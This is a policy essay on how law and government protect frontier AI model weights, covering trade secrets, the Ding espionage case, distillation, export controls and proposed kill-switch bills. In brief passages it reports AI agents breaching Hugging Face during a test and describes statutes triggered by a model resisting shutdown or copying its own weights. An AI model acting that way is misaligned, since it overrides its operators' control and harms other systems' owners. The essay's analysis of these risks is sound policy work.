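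Neither a company nor a government can keep a capability exclusive for years just by guarding the model weights. It would also have to stop others, at home and abroad, from doing research, buying chips and publishing their results. No company can do that, and even a large state can do so only in part.

A short lead could become much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's position five months later. At today's research speed, the leader is ahead by five months of ordinary progress. If AI makes research four times as fast for any developer that reaches a certain stage, the follower is still five months behind, but the gap in ability grows to 20 months of ordinary progress. At ten times the speed, it grows to 50 months.

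The real effect could be much smaller. Researchers need chips and time for experiments, so a model that writes code ten times as fast does not make research ten times as fast. Followers could also catch up sooner by distilling the leader's model or copying its methods. But a company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it, and that part of its lead doesn't appear in public comparisons. A thief who took such a model and had enough chips could also use it to build its successors.

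The case for involving the state in guarding weights therefore depends heavily on how fast research will go. If progress stays near its present pace, a theft mostly means that the company loses a few months of advantage and defenders lose a few months of preparation, which may not justify the most expensive protection. If research becomes several times faster, the same few months could determine who leads for a much longer period. The buildings and chips for the strongest protection take years to prepare, so companies and governments would have to commit to them before they know whether research will speed up.

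## What the law gives a private holder

A company that leads its rivals by only a few months needs legal protection that works fast. It has to rely on laws written for other purposes: copyright, trade secret law, statutes against espionage and hacking, and contract. A copyright binds everyone, a trade secret binds people who obtain it improperly or know that someone else did, and a contract binds only its parties.

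### Copyright

Copyright would protect a company best, because it would bar strangers from copying the weights even after a leak. But Henderson and Lemley (2025) conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights.

American copyright requires a human author, so the Copyright Office refuses to register what a machine produces automatically. It compares typing a prompt to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, since the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the weights.

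Weights also look more functional than expressive. The copyright statute excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, whatever form they take. A company could point out that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer executes, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of a program a person wrote, while no person wrote the weights.

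Other copyright arguments look no better. A company might claim its training data as a compilation, but copyright covers a compilation only if someone selected its contents creatively, and taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. The company might also train the model to memorise text it owns, then argue that anyone who copies the model copies the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company will try this in court, because authors suing AI companies make the same argument about their own books. Copyright may well cover the software that runs the weights, but a thief can run them with other software.

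All this is a prediction, since no court appears to have ruled on copyright in the weights of a frontier model.

### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

Trade secret law fits closed weights better than copyright does because it does not require an author. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets American companies sue in federal court over information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily work it out. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A 2016 European Union directive sets nearly the same conditions.

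In both systems, the owner must also prove that the defendant did something wrong, such as stealing the information, bribing someone for it, or using it knowing that someone else had stolen it. A competitor who discovers the same information independently, or works it out by studying a product, has usually done nothing wrong.

Frontier weights are valuable because they are secret. A company can share them with a partner under a promise of confidentiality, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, and keep its trade secret protection. It loses that protection if it publishes them, so Moonshot has no trade secret in the Kimi K3 weights, which it published.

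Under the reasonable-measures rule, the law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable, though not necessarily perfect, steps to guard it. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a case about drawings of printing-press parts, Judge Richard Posner weighed the benefit of each precaution against its expense and the delay it would cause the owner's own engineers. He also treated a company's precautions as evidence that its drawings are valuable and that a competitor who has them obtained them dishonestly.

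A company near SL3 would almost certainly pass this test. A judge is unlikely to require SL5, which no company has reached. A company that left its weights on an unprotected server might fail, although one mistake in an otherwise careful programme would not necessarily make it fail. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to take ordinary precautions, but little reason to prepare for an attack by a leading state.

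### The roof that du Pont did not need

In March 1969, an unknown client hired two photographers in Texas, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to photograph a chemical plant that du Pont was building. They took 16 photographs from a plane over the site. Du Pont planned to make methanol there by a secret process, and because the plant had no roof yet, an expert could work out parts of the process from the air. The Christophers had not trespassed or broken a promise, and they had flown where any pilot may fly. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court still held that du Pont could sue them.

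The judges accepted that a company may have to put up ordinary fences, but said a roof over a half-built plant would have been an "enormous expense" to stop "a school boy's trick". Du Pont could do without the roof because the law prohibited the photographs. The Christophers also had to name their client, which physical security could not have forced them to do.

Mark Lemley generalizes from cases of this kind in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (2008). He argues that without legal protection, companies would spend too much on walls and locks, hire only people they already trusted, and avoid showing their methods to partners. Trade secret law lets them spend less on hiding information and share more of it. By the same reasoning, courts should not read the reasonable-measures rule too strictly, or companies will have to overspend on security despite the law.

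For model weights, this saving may harm the public. In the earlier example of Gordon and Loeb's model, a company that would lose $10 billion in a theft spends $216 million on security and accepts a 3.2% risk. Suppose it expects a court to award it 40% of any loss. It then has only $6 billion at stake, so it spends $145 million and accepts a 4.1% risk. Now suppose it expects no award, but fear of prosecution deters enough thieves to cut the risk it would face without any security from 10% to 6%. The company again spends $145 million, but the risk falls to 2.4%. Compensation therefore raises the risk to outsiders, who would suffer from a theft and receive nothing, while deterrence lowers it.

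The threat of a lawsuit deterred people like the Christophers because they lived and worked within reach of a Texas court. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from a lawsuit, so a company still has to pay for its own protection against that attacker.

### Criminal law and the Ding case

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering a computer without authorisation, so prosecutors can use it to charge a hacker who breaks into a company's servers. The Act is less useful against employees. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who had searched a police database in return for money. The Supreme Court decided that someone allowed to use a system does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer with permission to open the weight files would therefore probably not violate the Act by copying them for a rival.

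The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers that engineer. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count and requires no link to another country, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

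The government used both charges against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, the files described Google's AI chips and networking cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He did not take model weights. The 2024 indictment alleged that he avoided immediate detection by pasting the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converting the notes into PDF files.

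While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identity card to make him seem present while he promoted Zhisuan in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, but a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

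In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. Courthouse News reported that he had earlier rejected Ding's argument that the charge requires a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. But prosecutors had to prove what Ding knew or intended when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. The judge found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind during that period. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent programme until late 2023.

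Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September, Chhabria imposed 12 months less one day, which was above the standard range of zero to six months that he thought too lenient. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. The fine is $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026), but $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the government is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

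The sentence may deter employees less than prosecutors hoped, but a conviction and nearly a year in prison are still a severe penalty for a well-paid engineer. Slow prosecution is a bigger problem for a holder of weights. The jury reached its verdict 44 months after Ding uploaded the first files. If he had taken a model with a five-month lead, that lead would have been gone years before the trial.

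### After a leak

A company's legal position after a theft depends mainly on who has the copy and what that person knew.

| Who has the weights | What the company can seek in an American court | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The thief | An order to stop using the weights and delete them, and damages, which a judge can increase for malice | Hidden copies, and a thief who cannot pay |
| A business that knew, or should have known, of the theft | The same | Proving what it knew |
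| Someone who received them in good faith | An order or a fee covering use after a warning | Work that the recipient has already built on them |
| Someone who downloaded them after public release by the thief | Perhaps nothing | The weights may no longer be secret |
| A foreign company that trades in the United States | Damages, sometimes for sales worldwide | Getting evidence from abroad |
| A foreign holder with no American ties | A judgment that the holder can ignore | No means of enforcing it |

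A judge can issue a temporary order within days and, in extraordinary cases, have officers seize property before the defendant knows about the lawsuit. But the company first has to find out who has the weights.

Where courts have authority, these rules settle a question that divided followers of Kant and Locke. Someone who runs a stolen copy of the weights on his own chips has a legal duty to stop once he has reason to know it was stolen. He has no such duty if he trained an equally capable model himself, so the company has a right against wrongdoers but no monopoly on the model's capabilities.

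Public release can end even this right. In 1999, someone published DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and the body that licensed the encryption sued Andrew Bunner, who had put a copy on his website. A California appeals court decided in 2004 that he could keep it there while the case went on, because the information had probably spread too widely to still be a secret. After its Llama weights spread in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted them, but Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. A thief who releases weights still owes damages, but hardly anyone could pay what a frontier model is worth.

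American law is easier to enforce against a foreign company that does business in the United States than against one that doesn't. Engineers who left the American company Motorola Solutions for Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, took thousands of documents with them. In 2024, a federal appeals court allowed Motorola to claim profits that Hytera had made worldwide, because Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows. A company with no sales or assets in the United States could have stayed away from the trial.

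Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when thieves or their customers are overseas. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, also requires the government to sanction foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first such sanctions, imposed in February 2026 on a Russian dealer in hacking tools, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The case concerned eight secret methods of breaking into software that an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen, according to the US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*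 (2026).

On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four firms connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, under the Act. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five firms' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified "necessary measures" in reply, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

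Sanctions can hurt a firm that no American court can reach. Because officials do not have to convince a jury first, they can also sanction a firm that did nothing wrong. Sanctions do not bring back the weights, and they have little effect on a holder that does not need American money. Only a government can impose them, so a company whose weights are in foreign hands has to ask for sanctions and depends on its government's willingness to quarrel with another state.

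### Remedies against distillation

A rival that trains on a model's answers does not copy the model's weights. It does not infringe the company's copyright in the answers either, because American law probably doesn't recognise one, and most companies assign any rights they have in the answers to their customers. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works would help the company.

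Companies therefore rely on their terms of use, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models. Most American courts treat such terms as binding if the website gave clear notice of them. But federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a private copyright. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius lost because it did not own the lyrics and was trying to control their reproduction by contract. Henderson and Lemley regard distillation as almost the same situation. Some other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision, and are more willing to enforce such terms, so the result may depend on where the company sues.

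Even an enforceable contract binds only the customer. People often post collections of model answers online, and a developer who trains on one has not agreed to the contract. If the customer is a small firm or a shell company, a judgment against it is worth little. Damages are also hard to calculate. According to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had sued for money or an injunction over its terms of use by 2025. They suspect that AI companies fear a victory would help the websites whose own terms the companies may have broken when they collected training data.

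Trade secret law offers a slightly better chance. Reverse engineering is lawful, but obtaining a secret by misrepresentation is not, and fake accounts involve misrepresentation. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website that gave individual quotes to anyone. A federal appeals court held that collection on that scale could be improper and compared it to the aerial photographs of du Pont's plant. Anthropic could make the same argument about the 16 million exchanges it counted. A distiller could reply that the quotes reproduced much of Compulife's secret database, while a model's answers reveal none of its weights. Anthropic would then have to identify another secret that the answers revealed.

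A rival's liability under computer crime law depends on whether the company has banned it. Under *Van Buren*, a customer who merely breaks the terms of use does not violate that law. A developer that returns under false names after being banned faces more legal risk, because a federal appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that continuing to use a site after an express ban can be unauthorised access. Sanctions under the 2023 Act require a theft of trade secrets, so officials who wanted to sanction Moonshot under it would have to treat distillation as such a theft.

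Henderson and Lemley think it is mostly good that companies cannot forbid distillation by contract, because such terms restrict competition, discourage honest research, and give companies control over text that nobody owns. They concede that companies also lose a means of stopping harmful uses, but they want legislators to decide which uses to forbid. This is a strong argument against letting companies' lawyers write the rules, but it does not rule out Fedasiuk's proposal to punish the use of fake accounts.

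### The limits of private self-defence

A company may do almost anything on its own systems to stop an intruder. It may block traffic, close accounts, record the intruder's actions and lead him to decoys. A decoy might be a useless weight file with a pattern in its numbers that would let the company recognise a copy later. The company may also trace an attack using its own records and information that other network operators volunteer.

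A private holder may not enter an attacker's computer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims, although it exempts lawful operations by police and intelligence agencies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to take defensive measures, but not those that break into or substantially harm other people's systems. A beacon is code in a decoy file that reports its location when a thief opens the file. Its legality is uncertain because it runs on someone else's machine without permission.

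Companies have sometimes gone further. After hackers broke into Google in late 2009, its engineers gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source, the New York Times reported. They found signs on it of attacks on more than 30 other companies. The government did not publicly charge anyone at Google.

Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019 to make some of this lawful. It would have let victims who first told the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or delete their own stolen files. Neither version came to a vote. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert proposed that the president license private parties to act against cybercriminals, modelled on the letters of marque that governments once used to authorise private ships to attack enemy vessels. His bill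 expires in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. No exception for victims appears to have become law by October 2026.

Supporters of these bills argue that the police cannot investigate most attacks and that the victim often has the best evidence and can act soonest. Critics reply that victims will often blame the wrong party. Attackers plant false clues and work through hijacked computers, which may belong to a hospital or a school. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military officers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a counter-attack on the source would have targeted another American company. Even a company that identified its attacker correctly 90% of the time would hit an innocent party about twice in 20 counter-attacks.

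Escalation is another danger if the attacker is a state. A foreign government that finds an American company inside its intelligence service's network may assume that Washington sent it, and may retaliate against a power grid or another company. Others would then bear much of the risk of an operation that mostly benefits the company that strikes back. Supporters can answer that a licence could limit targets to criminal gangs and require official approval for each operation. That would reduce both dangers, but it would also prevent companies with frontier weights from striking back at states, the attackers they have most reason to fear.

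Counter-attack is also a poor way to recover weights, since the thief may have other copies. Its main benefit would be evidence of who took them, which a company needs for a lawsuit and a government needs for sanctions. Intelligence agencies can often gather that evidence with less risk of a misunderstanding, because their government decides when to run the operation and has to deal with the consequences. If officials instead license a company, choose its targets and answer for its mistakes, the company is doing the state's work under contract more than defending itself.

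## Public rules over a private holder

A government that helps a company guard its weights will usually want a say in what the company does with them. The company can keep the weights and still be bound by legally enforceable rules, as banks are. The European Union and several American states have such rules for frontier models. In June 2026, the American government also used an older export law against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Two bills introduced in Congress the following month would explicitly empower officials to stop a model.

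### Duties to protect the weights

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it.

A voluntary code of practice partly defines "adequate". Signatories state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state groups, and choose security measures to match. They also promise to make a first report on stolen weights within five days. The code sensibly exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. Open models are only about half a year behind the frontier, so a model could become exempt within a year of its release.

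California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to resemble California's law but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law | Developers covered | Duty on weights | Time to report an incident | Enforcer and highest fine |
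|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No undue delay; five days for stolen weights under the code | European Commission; 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Mainly those with models above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish security practices and follow them | 15 days | State attorney general; $1 million per violation |
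| New York RAISE Act | Roughly the same | Much the same | 72 hours | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

Under California's law, a theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its weights might not have to report it to the state. The American laws also let each company write its own standard, so a company can comply by promising little and doing what it promised.

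### Lessons from other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines seven American schemes that make firms adopt security standards, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies set up some of the schemes and industry groups set up others, in each case because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security.

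The study found that a scheme needs a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce the requirements. When one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. By that test, SB 53 has two weaknesses, since it lets companies set their own requirements and doesn't require outside audits.

Mitch and colleagues describe four arrangements for AI and rate each one.

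| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that a federal agency enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about schemes that nobody has tried for frontier AI. Only the first arrangement could force a company to prepare for an attack by a foreign state. Inspectors would visit in person, government hackers would test the defences, and the agency could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues think that this arrangement is justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter schemes may be enough if it could not.

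The second arrangement works only on companies that want federal contracts. In 2026, the government excluded Anthropic from those contracts. A company that has already lost the government's business has little reason to meet the conditions for getting it.

### The export order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. No law required this restriction. An executive order of 2 June then created a way for AI companies to cooperate voluntarily with the government on the release of frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

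Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the order should go further and make testing mandatory for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also described politics as slow.

Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or to transfer either one to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's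 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security knew of no earlier order as broad as this one. The department did not publish the letter or its reasons, and the text became public only when Bloomberg obtained it.

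On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Business Standard later reported that the government had considered limits on foreign access but held off, an account that leaves out these 18 days.

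Anthropic alone held the weights throughout, but officials did not need a copy, a court order or entry to a data centre to take the models off the market. Exclusive possession therefore gave the company very little independence from its own government.

### Whether serving a model is an export

American export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. They also treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a Canadian engineer opened a file of controlled weights at a company's San Francisco office, that would probably be a deemed export to Canada.

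A customer sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote use, which would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

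Commerce could reply that customers can obtain some of the model's abilities by distilling it. In response, the essay points to object code, which the rules leave out of deemed exports even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is imperfect because distillation can be automated. Still, a concern about distillation would justify limiting bulk use by suspected rivals, but hardly cutting off a Canadian lawyer who asks a few questions a day.

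The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This theory better fits the officials' fear of what the models might write. But the letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

The legal grounds that the letter did cite also fit the order poorly. One was a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The other lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports gave officials some basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence, but says nobody had used these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement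 before.

Sanctions law might not have worked better. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The order ended a week later, probably too soon for a ruling, so the legal question remains open. The government's legal position is therefore strongest where a copy of the weights would leave the company and weakest where a customer only uses the model, which was what worried officials in June. Even for weights, the rules are incomplete because in 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have listed them as a controlled item.

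### Two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in July 2026 would replace this improvised authority with a specific one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals mainly with models that escape control. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a general scheme of disclosure, audits and emergency orders.

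| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Systems covered | Those that took over $100 million of computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside users the year before | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Trigger | An incident that has happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
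| Duties on weights | Preserve them after an order | Publish how the company secures them, meet a federal minimum, and report unauthorised access within 72 hours |
| Length of an order | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Review | Reconsideration by the department within five days, and an appeals court | A hearing and decision within 30 days, then a federal court |
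| Highest fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out each order itself, and the department would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. An order could require a shutdown or a milder step, such as cutting off suspicious accounts or slowing the model down.

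The Kill Switch Act does little to secure weights. It treats a model obtaining its own weights without permission as loss of control, but a foreign spy copying the same file is not a "covered incident". The duty to preserve the weights after an order stops a company from destroying evidence, but it also means that the weights of a model dangerous enough to shut down still exist and could be stolen.

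The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during a structured test of an unreleased model, and that the bill excludes both incidents in such tests and systems not offered to outsiders.

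The FRONTIER Act would do much more to protect weights. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, including the part on securing unpublished weights, so companies could no longer choose an easy standard. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough, which the audit does not establish. Unlike California, the federal government would require reports of any unauthorised access to weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

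The emergency power could also protect weights indirectly. The secretary may make an order conditional on "specified safeguards or security measures", so he could suspend work on a model until the company had secured it to a certain standard. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. In practice, it would bind the developer and people who work with the developer, but a foreign laboratory with a stolen or distilled copy would ignore it.

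The bill would also limit the government. Its procedure would become the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The bill might not have prevented the June order, because Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence and officials could have said they were acting on a different ground.

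### Pledges and statutes

Companies sometimes restrain themselves, despite the claim that only public rules can bind a holder of weights. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). He said no security incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

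But nobody else had to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic could also shorten or cancel its delay at any time.

Amodei accepts that this is a problem. In the same essay, he welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that technology companies signed with President Trump in September, but argued that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its commitments. If each of the six chief executives who signed has a 95% chance of keeping his word, the chance that all six will is about 74%. It could be lower in practice, since the others have a reason to follow if one company defects.

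He therefore asked Congress for binding rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists his proposals:

- Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access that employees have.
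- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, more capable model to help build its successors.
- The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards.

Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days on its own, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much further a company will go if its rivals have to do the same. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that slow its competitors, and it had gone public two weeks earlier. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but the argument about defection does not depend on who makes it.

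Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

A statute changes a company's behaviour only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. In the earlier example of Gordon and Loeb's model, obeying a rule that required the best level of security for society would leave the company $468 million worse off. One California fine of $1 million would be too small to make the company obey. Daily fines of $1 million, which the FRONTIER Act would allow for breaches of its disclosure and audit rules, would take 468 days to reach $468 million. The EU's highest fine would exceed that amount for any company with a yearly turnover above $15.6 billion. If officials had only an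 even chance of noticing the breach, the fine would have to be twice as large.

Courts can issue injunctions as well as fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could ask for an injunction, and a company that ignored it would be defying a judge. Companies also have their reputations to protect, since customers who store their own secrets with an AI company may leave after it breaks a security law.

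Anthropic's costly delay shows that a holder can restrain itself without public rules, so the restraint claim is too strong if it means that only public rules can restrain a holder. But a company can withdraw its own pledge, and the pledge does not bind rivals who never made it. A statute avoids both problems and gives inspectors the right to check whether the company is telling the truth. This matters most for precautions that put a careful company at a disadvantage, such as slowing down to secure the weights.

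### Objections to official power

Many critics fear the official who gives the orders more than they fear the company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's essay spends pages on making AI behave and none on making the regulator behave. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the government was "far more likely" to misuse the Kill Switch Act than to stop an emergency with it, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

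The June order supports them. In an unpublished letter, one official cut off the products of a single company. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling it out. But the order also weakens the case for passing no law, since officials used this power without any statute written for AI. A good statute could require officials to give reasons, hear the company and answer to a court.

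The two bills differ a good deal in how well they do this. The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and treats the department's silence on a petition as a refusal, though the company can go to an appeals court. The FRONTIER Act requires written findings, notice to Congress and publication of final orders, and puts the burden of proof at the hearing on the secretary. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could last 45 days, nearly a third of a five-month lead, so a secretary who wanted to hurt a company could do so before any judge looked at the evidence.

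Le Pogam raises a second worry, that incumbents with many lawyers will write the rules to suit themselves and then "close the club behind them". Both bills try to avoid this by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier.

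Such thresholds create the opposite problem. The under secretary could raise the limit of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, in two years a developer could match a model trained at that limit today with an eighth of the computing power. A small company's model could then be as dangerous as one the law covers today and still escape every duty. Rules based on what a model can do would avoid this, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law applies to it.

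Verifiers may also become too friendly to the companies that choose them. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious failings, but it would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for leniency, so deterrence would depend largely on how willing officials are to revoke licences.

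Thierer also objects that companies will do only what the standard requires, which would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety". This could happen with companies that now do more than the minimum. But how safe an ability is from thieves depends largely on the company that guards its weights least carefully, so raising that company's security may be worth some loss of effort elsewhere. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm even if they followed every rule, which would give them a reason to do more.

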